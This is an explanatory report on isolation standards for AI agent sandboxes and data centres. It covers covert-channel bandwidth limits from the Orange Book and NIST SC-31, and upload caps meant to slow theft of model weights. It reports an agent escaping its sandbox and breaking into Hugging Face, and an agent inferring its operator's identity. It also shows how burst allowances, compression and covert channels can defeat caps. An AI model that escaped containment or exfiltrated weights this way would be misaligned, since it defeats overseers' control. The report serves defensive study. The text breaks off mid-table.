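# Numerical isolation standards for AI sandboxes and data centres

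## What an isolation standard for an AI system specifies

An isolation standard is a written specification of how an AI system must be separated from the networks, machines and people around it, and how to check that the separation holds. Some standards contain numbers, such as a maximum amount of data per day. Others name mechanisms that the operator must install, or require a number but let the operator choose it. Most of the mechanisms are older than modern AI. Computer engineers developed them to run untrusted programs or to let several users share one machine, and AI developers later adopted them.

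### Why operators isolate AI systems

The AI systems to be isolated are mostly agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Very often the tool is a computer on which the agent can run code. In the basic arrangement described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent writes code, a sandbox runs it and returns the output, and the agent can then write more. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program or an agent can run without reaching what is outside it. The mechanisms that separate inside from outside form its boundary.

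According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, users who must approve every command before it runs tend to stop reading what they approve. NVIDIA considers the main threat to be an outsider hiding instructions in a file, which the agent reads and then follows with all the permissions of the user who started it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) goes further and treats the agent itself as the adversary, whether an outsider has tricked it or the model has gone wrong on its own. This is a threat model, a statement of which opponents and failures a protection has to withstand. Practice seems to lag well behind. In an informal survey of 80 people by Prasakis, 68 used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own professional and university circles and treats the figure as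 anecdotal.

Isolation matters more when a model is being run to find out whether it is dangerous. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Such a model may comply with requests that the customer version would refuse, so the test environment also has to prevent the harm that refusals would otherwise prevent. Some tests ask the agent to escape, according to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Agents can also escape without being asked to. In 2026, an OpenAI agent system got out of its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

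The model also needs protection. Model weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model, beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring. The copier could be a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee or an AI agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that three US agencies published practices for training and testing advanced AI in October 2026 and flagged the copying of weights as a particular concern.

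### The layers of isolation

Engineers can draw the isolation boundary at several depths. The shallower layers differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. Every program depends on the kernel, which controls memory, files and devices.

The lightest layer restricts a single process (a running program). A program needs the kernel for nearly everything it does outside its own memory, and the kernel can check each request against a list. Course notes from Rutgers University trace the Linux version to 2005, when it allowed a program four kinds of request and killed the program for any other. Modern filters are programmable and add little overhead. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured about 5 milliseconds of extra start-up time for a sandbox of this type. Process restrictions separate the program from files and connections it doesn't need, but it still shares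 the kernel with everything else on the machine.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs, so from inside it looks like a separate computer. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that one flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape. According to the Rutgers University notes, containers without further layers are not appropriate for hostile code. Containers are also the most common sandbox for agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

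A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. IBM developed the idea in the 1960s so that several teams could work on operating systems on one expensive mainframe without interfering with each other. To escape a virtual machine, code that has taken over its kernel must also defeat the hypervisor, the software that shares out the real hardware. Virtual machines on one computer share that hypervisor and usually the chips, so a program can learn something about its neighbour by timing its own memory accesses. The traditional objection to virtual machines is that they start slowly, and the Rutgers University notes give start-up times of tens of seconds to minutes. Stripped-down versions called microVMs can start much faster. E2B, a commercial service for agents, starts one in under 200 milliseconds. For one microVM product, the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes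 for agentic AI* lists what an agent can reach: the current project's files, whatever the user deliberately brings in, and such network access as the policy in force permits. The agent cannot reach the host's other files, running programs or passwords.

That network policy matters because a separate kernel doesn't restrict network traffic. An agent in a well-built virtual machine with an open internet connection is unlikely to damage the host computer, but it can send the project's files to anyone and attack other machines. Prasakis therefore distinguishes the boundary between the agent and its host from the boundary between the agent and every other machine. The usual control at the second boundary is an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions and blocks everything else. The agent is still connected to the listed destinations, and any of them may pass data on.

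An allowlist also doesn't limit what an agent can learn from its own environment. Researchers at AISI blocked one agent's outside network access, except for internal relays to its language model. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the full name of the person operating the agent and part of the layout of the institute's cloud systems. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates.

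Separate hardware means a computer that runs only the AI workload, though it still shares a network, a building and administrators with other computers. An air gap also removes the network connection. The official US definition, which the cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) reproduces in a glossary, requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data cross between them only manually, under human control. People and storage media still move between the two sides, and malware has crossed air gaps on USB sticks. Researchers have also got data out of air-gapped computers using sound, heat and radio waves. These are covert channels, which pass information against the security policy through something not meant for communication.

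These six layers do not quite form a single numbered scale. AISI's own protocol for choosing a sandbox has separate ratings for the tools the model may use, its separation from the host, and its access to the network. A sandbox can rate strongly on one of these and very weakly on another.

### Agent sandboxes and compute containment

An AI model usually runs outside the sandbox. In AISI's test software, a controlling program, also outside the sandbox, receives the model's requests and sends the corresponding commands into the sandbox, where they run. The sandbox holds the agent's workspace, meaning the files it edits and the programs it starts. The model's weights are on other computers, typically in a data centre if the model is large.

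Isolating those computers is a separate job, which this report calls compute containment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on it in 2026. According to Mondaq's summary, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft covers access, management, computation and data storage in AI data centres, and divides responsibility among the centre's operator, its tenants and the model owners.

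Success at one job does not ensure success at the other. A perfect workspace sandbox does not stop an employee from copying the weights from the server, and an agent that escapes its workspace can do serious harm without accessing its own weights. A stolen password fits into a few dozen bytes, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a limit on outgoing data that would make stealing the weights very slow would still let the password out immediately.

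The two boundaries meet where the agent's workspace and its model exchange text. The agent cannot work without this exchange, so an operator cannot close the path without switching the agent off. AISI left only this path open in its experiment.

### Four kinds of number

When a standard does contain a number, the number can be of several quite different kinds. The example requirements that follow are invented.

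One kind is a ceiling on a physical quantity or a data rate, such as "The model servers may send out no more than 20 gigabytes in any 24 hours." If it specifies a unit, a period and a place of measurement, as it must, a ceiling is the easiest of the four kinds to check. An egress cap is a ceiling on the data that may leave a protected set of machines in a given time. The usual measure for a single channel is its bandwidth, the rate at which it carries data.

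A requirement can use a grade on a scale, as in "An agent that can find new software flaws must run at isolation level 3 or higher." The 3 is a name for a set of measures, not a quantity, so level 4 is not twice level 2, and an assessor has to check the measures themselves because no instrument can measure the level. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* is an official example. It has one set of security measures each for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems, with guidance on how each organisation may tailor its set.

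A standard can also limit the failure rate measured in tests, such as "In 300 attempts by the test agent to leave the sandbox, none may succeed." Passing this test makes an escape rate above 1% per attempt unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller rates. If the true chance of escape were 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The result also applies only to attempts like those in the test, by an agent no more capable than the test agent. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents break out of containers.

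The fourth kind is a time limit for responding, such as "The operator must be able to cut all of an agent's connections within 60 seconds of an alarm." A limit of an hour gives a person time to read the alarm and think, while a limit of one second requires an automatic switch. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If they are right, an operator could meet a generous time limit and still cut the connections too late.

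### Fixed limits, locally set limits and requirements without a number

A fixed numerical limit is a value that a standard applies to every system, regardless of the opponent or the year. The 20 gigabytes in the invented example would be a fixed limit if every operator had to observe it.

A locally set limit is a value that the standard requires but leaves each organisation to choose. A good example is in NIST's catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Under one entry, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, organisations must reduce the maximum bandwidth of the covert channels they have identified to "organization-defined values", so two organisations can choose values a thousand times apart and both comply.

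Someone has to set the values that the NIST catalogue leaves open, but it need not be the person running the system. The Department of Education's *System and Communications Protection Standards* (2025) combine the NIST measures with the department's own values. For US systems that handle national security matters, a central committee, CNSS, has published a table of values for the open parameters. A value from that table looks fixed to the administrator of such a system, but the committee can revise it.

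Many requirements contain no number, but some of these are still exact. NVIDIA lists as mandatory that the sandbox block an agent from writing files outside its workspace, which a tester can check by trying to write such a file. Other requirements use an adverb where a number is needed. According to National Law Review's summary, the October 2026 practices of the three US agencies include building mechanisms to "rapidly" block, contain or terminate an agent. An operator and an auditor could agree on that wording and still differ by a factor of a hundred on how quickly the mechanisms must act.

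### What to ask about a limit

Readers can learn little from a limit unless they know who chose the value and why. It might come from a calculation based on a threat model, from what the equipment of the day could manage, or from a compromise between the people who bear the risk and the people who pay for the protection. When circumstances change, a reader who has the calculation can redo it with new figures, but the parties to a compromise have to negotiate again. NVIDIA tells readers to fit even its mandatory measures to their own organisation's risk tolerance, which leaves the decision to whoever operates the agent, though others may suffer if the agent escapes.

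A standard can set a sound value but specify a poor test of compliance. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation*, a practitioners' guide, suggests listing each property of a sandbox as a claim alongside its evidence. For example, the evidence that no direct network traffic leaves is a test in which a program tries to send some and fails. The test also has to match the installation in use. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent systems and found that several protections failed in practice even against attackers of modest ability, and that secure operation required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. A certificate for the product as its maker configured it would therefore be weak evidence of compliance for a copy that a customer had set up hastily.

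A limit may also become inadequate when the system or the opponent changes. AISI assumes that more capable models and higher-stakes tests need more secure sandboxes, which implies that a setting adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor. Traditional incident response isolates the affected machine, but an agent may hold accounts on many connected services. Participants in the NIST workshop doubted that isolating a single host would be enough to stop such an agent, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The machine's outgoing traffic could stay under its cap while the agent continued to act through an account on another service.

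## The covert-channel limits of the 1985 Orange Book

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else has written. An operating system can stop the program from reading the customer's other data, but it is harder to stop the program from passing on the data it was given. Wrong results leave the customer with evidence, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

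Some leaks are obvious, such as saving the data in a file for the program's owner or sending a message to another program the owner controls. Others are harder to see. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode a few bits in the amount. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program on the same machine measures changes in its own speed. Other users disturb this signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can transmit the information reliably as long as the program has some effect on the machine, however small.

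Lampson's rule for total isolation, that a confined program may not call any other program, would solve the problem, but he thought it quite impractical because it rules out even requests to the operating system. He preferred to let the customer specify what the program puts into each channel. The operating system would then slow the program down, or add spurious disk accesses, until its effect on the machine matched the specification. That could be inefficient. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a more efficient alternative, limiting the capacity of the covert channels, which requires someone to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

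### Three values and the reasons for them

The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, also known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and made it a department standard in December 1985. It includes requirements for multilevel systems, in which people with different security clearances share one machine. Suppose a user with a low clearance plants a Trojan horse, a program that secretly works for its author, and a user with a Top Secret clearance runs it. The operating system will not let the program copy Top Secret data into a file that the first user can read, but the program may still be able to signal the data, bit by bit, to a second program that the first user is running.

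The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives the values. A channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second counts as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. The Department of Defense thought it inappropriate to call a computer secure if information could leak from it as fast as a common device normally output data.

The Orange Book considers a channel below 1 bit per second acceptable in most uses because closing it could be very expensive. Every multilevel system had some slow channels deep in its design, and many of the techniques for closing them also slow the machine for legitimate users.

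The third value is a tenth of a bit per second. Wherever possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that can exceed this rate, by recording the relevant events so that an administrator can look for leaks. The department reasoned that auditing does not hurt performance, so it could cover channels that could not be closed without slowing the system too much.

None of these reasons concerns how large a secret is, how long it must stay secret or who wants it. The first is based on the equipment of the day, and the other two on the burden of protection. The National Computer Security Center, which evaluated products against the criteria, later admitted as much. Its *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), whose main author was Virgil Gligor, describes the values of 0.1 and 1 as "not justified based on any specific policy". The guide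 also adds the word "old" in brackets when it refers to the terminals behind the value of 100.

### What each class had to do

The criteria sorted systems into classes, from D (lowest) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (highest). Developers did not have to address covert channels in systems below B2. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) explain that C1 and C2 systems would have no such channels because they would always run at a single security level. A B1 system would probably have many, but the criteria did not restrict them.

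For class B2, the developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels, in which one program writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. Class B3 added timing channels, in which one program affects how quickly the system responds to another. Class A1 also required formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of the system's specification. In all three classes, the developer had to determine the maximum bandwidth of every channel found, by measurement or engineering estimate. The developer also had to document the trade-offs in restricting the channels and test whether the restrictions worked.

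The criteria required the system to be able to audit the use of storage channels, but did not require anyone to turn the auditing on. According to the National Computer Security Center, audit records may not show whether an operation was part of a leak, because the same operation can also serve ordinary work. If a leaker encrypts the data first, nobody can tell from the records what got out.

It is less clear whether the three values were binding. Proctor and Neumann wrote that a B2 design must avoid all storage channels above 1 bit per second. A year later, Gligor wrote that the limits were not part of the criteria and that accreditors, the officials who approve a system for use, were to set them according to the threats at each site. The guideline's use of "should" and "wherever possible" supports Gligor's reading. If he is right, developers had to report a number for each channel, but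 accreditors set the permitted number locally, and the official values were only suggestions.

### Measuring a channel

The 1993 guide describes a covert channel in Secure Xenix, a UNIX-family operating system, running on an IBM PS/2 Model 80. The system keeps a fixed-size table of files in use. The sending program either fills this table or leaves room in it, and the receiving program then tries to open a file. The receiver records a 1 if the attempt fails, because the table is full, and a 0 if it succeeds.

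To find the bandwidth, the analyst adds up the time needed for one bit. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds on this machine, closing one takes 0.2, and switching the processor from one program to the other takes 3. Each bit needs two switches, there and back, which makes 6 milliseconds. The rest depends on the previous bit, because a sender who wants the table full and finds it full has nothing to do. There are four cases (a 0 or a 1, after a 0 or a 1). Averaged over the four, reading the bit and preparing for the next takes 12.1 milliseconds and setting the bit takes 3.05. The bandwidth is therefore

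1000 / (12.1 + 3.05 + 6) = 47.28 bits per second.

This simple formula assumes that zeros and ones are equally common. But the four cases take 18, 18.2, 18.4 and 30 milliseconds, so a clever sender would choose a code that uses the slow case less often. The guide's second method, which Jonathan Millen based on information theory, finds the best rate that any code can achieve. It counts the different messages that fit into a given time. As the time gets longer, that number grows by a constant factor *x* per millisecond, and for this channel *x* is the largest solution of

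(1 − *x*^−18)(1 − *x*^−18.2) = *x*^−48.4.

The exponents on the left are the times for the two cases in which the table doesn't change, and 48.4 is the sum of the times for the two cases in which it does. The solution is about 1.0336, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second. The better code increases the sender's rate by less than 1%.

The two methods do not always agree so closely. The guide also examines a channel on the same computer that depends on whether a directory is empty, for which the simple formula gives 0.572 bits per second. The guide prints 0.512 for the second method, which must be an error, since the best possible rate cannot be lower than the rate of one particular code. Solving the guide's own equation gives about 0.74. Two competent analysts could therefore report figures about 30% apart for the same channel on the same machine,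 although both would fall between 0.1 and 1 bit per second.

Both methods assume that the channel has no noise, that only the sender and receiver are running on the machine, and that coordinating them takes no time. Other programs can reduce the bandwidth by up to about 75%, but there is no guarantee that they will be running. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) shows how much other activity can matter with a small example. Three users share a machine with two states, and any input from any of them flips the state. If the receiver knows what the third user has done, each look at the machine yields one bit about the sender, so the capacity is one bit per look. The capacity falls to zero if the receiver doesn't know and the third user is equally likely to have made an odd or an even number of inputs.

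For the same reason, the analyst has to use the fastest operations that would work in a real leak. In most UNIX systems, between about ten and forty operations could change or read the variable behind a typical channel. The analyst also takes the shortest switching time found in a large number of measurements (the guide mentions a hundred thousand). The developer records the configuration, because other evaluators must be able to repeat the result. Even the amount of memory can change the figure, since a machine with less memory spends more time moving data to and from the disk.

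### Faster machines and combined channels

All of these times are for one computer. If every operation ran twenty times faster, the same table in the same operating system would leak 1000 / (21.15 / 20), or about 946 bits per second. That rate is more than nine times the guideline's "high" value, up from the middle of its range, with no change to the program. The directory channel would rise from 0.572 to about 11 bits per second and would no longer be acceptable in most uses.

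The National Computer Security Center knew about the problem, and its guide recommends building adjustable delays into the operations that a channel uses, partly because one operating system may run on different hardware. An administrator can then hold the channel at 1 bit per second on a faster machine. At that rate each bit takes a full second, so the delay must average about 979 milliseconds on the PS/2 and about 999 on the faster machine. These delays are almost the same, but the delay is about 80 times as long as opening a file on the PS/2 and more than 1,600 times as long on the faster machine. A fixed rate therefore slows legitimate users more, relative to what their machine could do, with every new generation of hardware, unless the designers can put the delay where those users seldom encounter it.

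A second weakness is that the values apply to each channel separately. The criteria did not require developers to consider the combined bandwidth of several channels, although the guide advises them to do so. For channels used simultaneously, it suggests adding the bandwidths. Twenty channels at 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable but would together carry 18 bits per second. Using channels one after another also helps the leaker, who can set several variables before handing over to the receiver, which reduces the time spent switching. The guide approximates this by setting the switching time to zero, which would raise the table channel from 47.28 to 66 bits per second.

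A rate is also the wrong measure for a channel that passes a fixed amount of data and then disappears, because bandwidth calculations normally assume that a channel can run indefinitely. According to the guide, such a channel still needs attention if the amount is large, but the guideline sets no limit on the total that may leak.

### What one bit per second gives away

The time to leak a secret is its size divided by the bandwidth. The table applies this to the guideline's three values, counting a megabyte as 8 million bits.

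| Secret | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit key | 11 minutes | 64 seconds | under 1 second |
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 256 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| One-megabyte document | 2.5 years | 93 days | 22 hours |

At the rate the department considered acceptable in most uses, leaking an encryption key of a length common today would take a little over four minutes, while leaking the weights of a large AI model would take tens of thousands of years.

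Two examples in the 1993 guide show how much the acceptable rate depends on the secret. In one, a system that processes classified satellite images of crops has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. Each image has 512 × 512 points of 8 bits each, so it takes about 200 seconds to leak, and a spy could get 18 images in an hour. An application may use up to 10,000 images, so this is less than 0.2% of the data, and auditing would probably detect a channel in use for that long. The National Computer Security Center concludes that the channel is harmless enough to ignore in this setting. This assumes that no small group of images is worth much more than the rest.

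In the other example, the system generates 64-bit keys, each valid for a working session of eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under the guideline, leaks a key in less than 11 minutes. The guide proposes a limit of 0.002 bits per second. At that rate a key takes at least eight hours to leak, by which time it has expired. Even this limit is lenient, because after about five and a half hours the spy would have 40 of the 64 bits and could find the other 24 by trying all 17 million combinations.

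The acceptable rates in these two examples differ by a factor of five million. Readers can repeat each calculation with other figures. For a 256-bit key that stays in use for a year, dividing the size by the lifetime gives about 0.000008 bits per second. According to the guide, the acceptable rate also depends on who might receive the leak. A rate of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable in a B2 system that holds only Secret and Top Secret data and cannot leak anything below the Secret level, but the same rate might be unacceptable in an A1 system with a wider range of users. How easy a channel is to use also matters. One way of signalling through the processor's schedule could reach 5 to 300 bits per second on a fast workstation of the time, but background activity made it so hard to use that a spy would probably choose a slower channel.

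### Proctor and Neumann's objection

Proctor and Neumann, of the research institute SRI International, thought that most installations should not tolerate covert channels at any bandwidth. In one of their examples, a channel seems to carry one bit per second but is so noisy that only a millionth of a bit of usable information gets through each second. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question has to wait almost twelve days for it. In another, a bit arrives about every seventeen minutes and has a 25% chance of being wrong. If the spy has the answer sent nineteen times and believes whichever version arrives more often, they can be 99% confident after around five hours. Proctor and Neumann conclude that such noise leaves the compromise "postponed but not prevented".

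Both examples depend on a secret of a single bit. At a millionth of a bit per second, the one-megabyte document would take about 250,000 years to send, and most people would consider that prevention, not postponement. But the secret in a file may be much smaller than the file. A Trojan horse that can read the whole document can also pick out the one fact that matters and send only that, and a language model could do so even with text that its author had never seen. The table's figure of 93 days applies only if the spy needs the whole document.

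The guideline permits slow channels on the grounds that removing them reduces performance, but the evidence in the 1993 guide is mixed. In most systems, a program can leak 10 to 500 bits per second through the numbers assigned to new processes, because these normally count upwards and a receiver can see whether one has been skipped. Assigning the numbers at random reduces the leak to almost nothing, with a negligible effect on performance. Fuzzy time, which blurs the clocks that programs can see, slowed a VAX computer by 5 to 6%. A delay that applies only when a table is full has little effect on performance, because tables seldom fill up in normal work.

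Other remedies reduce performance. Processors that share a path to memory can slow each other down, and a program can use these slowdowns to signal to another program. The system can prevent this by running programs at the same time only when they have the same security level. If every waiting program has a different level, all processors but one stand idle.

Proctor and Neumann do not dispute that the performance loss is large on conventional machines. They call multilevel systems without covert channels "grossly impractical" in the state of the art of 1992, and doubt that anyone can remove the channels from a general-purpose multilevel processor. They propose giving each security level its own processor and sharing only simpler equipment, such as disk drives and network connections. A shared drive would serve the levels on a schedule, and activity at a higher level could not change when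 a lower one was served. This would leave the drive idle some of the time and sometimes cause long waits. They describe the drive in detail but acknowledge that nobody had tried to build one, so their answer to the performance argument is plausible but has no measurements to support it.

They do accept slow leaks in a few cases. One is an installation where all the classified data is tactical and loses its classification before it could leak out, which is the reasoning behind the guide's limit for eight-hour keys. Another is an installation that can put a price on all its data, because exploiting a slow channel may cost a spy more than the data is worth, or a system without covert channels may cost the owner too much. They consider such pricing foolish and perhaps illegal for national security secrets. They also tolerate covert channels where every user has clearance for everything or where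 no Trojan horse can be present, but bandwidth hardly matters in those cases.

### SC-31, a measurement without a value

SC-31, the covert-channel entry in NIST's catalogue of security measures (Special Publication 800-53), requires an organisation to identify the parts of a system's communications that could serve as covert channels and to estimate their maximum bandwidth. The organisation chooses whether to cover storage channels, timing channels or both. The text reproduced by CSF Tools gives no equivalent of the Orange Book's values of 100, 1 and 0.1.

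Of the three enhancements an organisation can add to SC-31, the first is to test some of the channels to see which ones a program could exploit, and the second is to set a local limit on maximum bandwidth. Gligor reads the Orange Book as also leaving this limit to local decision, but SC-31 gives no official starting value.

The third enhancement is to measure chosen channels in the system's operational environment, whereas the 1993 method assumed an otherwise idle machine. If other programs reduced the bandwidth of the table channel in Secure Xenix by 75%, it would measure about 12 bits per second instead of 47. An organisation that relied on a measurement taken when the system was busy could find its limit exceeded when the system was less busy.

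NIST does not include SC-31 in its baselines for low-impact, moderate-impact or high-impact systems, its privacy baseline, or its three baselines for operational technology such as industrial control systems. It considers covert-channel analysis meaningful where information might cross between security domains without authorisation, and gives the example of a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. The owner of such a system can adopt the whole high-impact baseline without looking for covert channels. An owner who adds SC-31 has to estimate the channels' bandwidths, but need not reduce any of them unless they also choose the second enhancement.

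## Caps on data leaving the servers that hold model weights

At 1 bit per second, the rate that the Orange Book accepted for most uses, model weights of 1 terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leak. An operator can therefore permit a much higher rate and still make theft slow. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) relies on the size of the weights to protect them.

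A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers and sends out only the model's answers. Text answers are small, so an egress cap on those servers could be high enough for the answers but too low for the weights. Most security measures are meant to keep attackers out, but Greenblatt's cap would limit what attackers can take even if they have taken over every server behind it.

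### Greenblatt's assumptions

The proposal depends on how much text a model generates in its lifetime compared with the size of its weights. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for spending a training budget, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the stored numbers that make up the weights). Greenblatt expects a developer's best model to generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as it was trained on, and possibly fewer. If demand were higher, the developer would do better to spend more on training a better model. He concludes that the number of tokens generated might be similar to the number of parameters, but the top of his range would be 2,000 tokens per parameter. He calls this ratio the main uncertainty in the proposal.

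Two other factors affect the ratio. Most of the tokens a model processes are input, which doesn't have to leave the servers. But developers generate far more text with their smaller, cheaper models, and Greenblatt thinks the scheme may work less well for those.

He illustrates the scale with a guess about GPT-6, which was then years away. He assumes weights of 100 terabytes and has the model write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, which makes 800 trillion tokens. If the developer could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, all the books would take up 10 terabytes. Attackers who controlled every bit of that compressed output could get only a tenth of the weights out of the servers.

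The figure of 0.1 bits per token is optimistic. Fabien Roger tested the idea for Greenblatt by training a small model to imitate a larger one and measuring how well it predicted the larger model's answers. Those predictions would compress the answers to below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights.

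### Enforcing a cap

Greenblatt thinks a cap is relatively simple to enforce. A device can count outgoing bytes without interpreting them, whereas a filter has to recognise stolen data, which attackers can disguise.

Greenblatt sketches a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Guards search everyone who leaves. Optical splitters on the outgoing cable feed several separate monitors, some of them made by unusual manufacturing processes so that one hidden flaw is less likely to disable them all. The cable can carry data only at a limited rate, which would slow a theft even if the monitors failed. Incoming data could use cables that physically work in only one direction. The operator also has to account for covert channels, such as the timing of messages, but Greenblatt expects the operator can keep these negligible.

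He is not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post. He gave a 25% chance that the scheme could relatively cheaply force attackers to break the data centre's physical security to get the weights. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee.

### How long copying takes

If attackers can use the whole cap, the time they need is

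time to copy = weight size / (shrinkage factor × daily cap).

The shrinkage factor is how many times smaller attackers can make the weights before sending them. Without shrinkage the factor is 1, so 1 terabyte of weights takes 1,000 / 100 = 10 days to send under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that attackers could shrink weights for transfer by up to 16 times with minimal trade-offs. With a factor of 16, the same transfer takes 1,000 / (16 × 100) = 0.625 days, or 15 hours.

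A cap only delays theft, so copying the weights has to take longer than the operator needs to detect the attack and cut the connection. Ten days leaves time for a weekly review of traffic, but fifteen hours may pass overnight. To restore the ten days, the operator would have to lower the cap to 6.25 gigabytes a day.

Attackers who use the whole cap would displace answers to customers, who would soon complain. To stay unnoticed, the attackers would have to generate fake traffic or hide the data in real answers, and Greenblatt expects that they could use only a small share of the cap that way. If that share were 5% (an invented figure), the transfer would take 12.5 days instead of 15 hours. But attackers who can finish before anyone can react don't need to stay unnoticed.

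### What customers need

The operator can't set a tiny cap, because it would also apply to the model's answers to customers. If customers need 1 terabyte of text a day, a cap of 100 gigabytes a day would block 90% of it.

Public estimates of how much data customers need are rough. A 2026 estimate puts OpenAI's output at about 1 terabyte of text a day and the weights of a leading model at about 1 terabyte. On those figures, a cap just high enough to serve customers would allow all the weights to leave the servers in about a day, or about 90 minutes if they were compressed 16-fold.

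The traffic figure starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The calculation assumes 2 bytes per token, counts half the tokens as output and multiplies by four, a guess at OpenAI's output relative to OpenRouter's. A trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 terabytes, but the calculation mistakenly uses 500 gigabytes. With that corrected, the same assumptions give about 4 terabytes a day, which would reduce the copying time from a day to six hours.

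Another 2026 estimate is based on Google, which was processing around a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of these were output and Google had ten sites, both of which are guesses, it sent out about 7 terabytes a day, or 700 gigabytes per site. Allowing for growth since then, the estimate is 1 to 10 terabytes per site per day. The estimate for the weights of a large model is also 1 to 10 terabytes, partly because Elon Musk has said that his company's Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters. Both 2026 estimates suggest that the largest services send out roughly a model's worth of text every day, or more.

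Both figures are daily totals, but traffic rises and falls during the day. An operator who doesn't want to delay answers at busy times needs a burst allowance, which lets more data out for a short period. Suppose the cap is a steady 100 gigabytes a day plus a reserve of 50 gigabytes for busy periods. Shrunk 16-fold, the 1-terabyte weights take up 62.5 gigabytes. If the reserve is full, attackers can send 50 gigabytes immediately and have to wait only for the other 12.5, which takes 3 hours instead of 15. With a full reserve of 62.5 gigabytes, they could send all the weights in 50 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

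A quota for each calendar day has a similar flaw, since attackers can send 100 gigabytes just before midnight and another 100 just after. A daily cap alone doesn't determine how quickly the weights can leave, so the standard also has to limit how much can leave in a minute or an hour. The slow cable in Greenblatt's data centre would do this physically.

### Compressing the answers

Operators can lower the cap without turning customers away if they compress the model's answers. Greenblatt proposes an inner data centre, which holds the protected model, and an outer one, which deals with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inner centre uses the weaker model to compress each answer, and the outer centre uses its copy to restore the text.

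The technique is called arithmetic coding. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and a token to which it gave probability *p* takes up about −log₂ *p* bits. A token given a 90% chance takes up 0.15 bits, and one given a chance of one in a thousand takes up about 10. Less data therefore has to leave the servers when the weaker model is better at predicting the stronger one's output.

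The operator can also keep some of the model's text on the servers. A model may write long reasoning that customers never see, or produce several answers of which only the best is sent out. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on computers next to the servers, under a separate cap.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests how far text can be compressed and reports the results as compression ratios, the compressed size divided by the original size. The common program gzip achieves about 0.33 on most text, and arithmetic coding with a language model achieves about 0.1 on Wikipedia. On real conversations with chatbots, the ratio was 0.18 with a general model and 0.09 after small adjustments to specialise the model in particular subjects.

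Giving up the exact wording allowed even smaller sizes. When the model first rewrote its answer as briefly as it could, the ratio on mathematics and coding questions fell to between 0.034 and 0.039, with no loss of quality on the benchmarks tested. The table applies these ratios to the estimate of 1 terabyte of text a day and 1 terabyte of weights, and assumes attackers can use the whole cap.

| Treatment of the answers | Lowest usable cap per day | Time to copy | With 16-fold shrinkage |
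|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| gzip (0.33) | 330 GB | 3 days | 4.5 hours |
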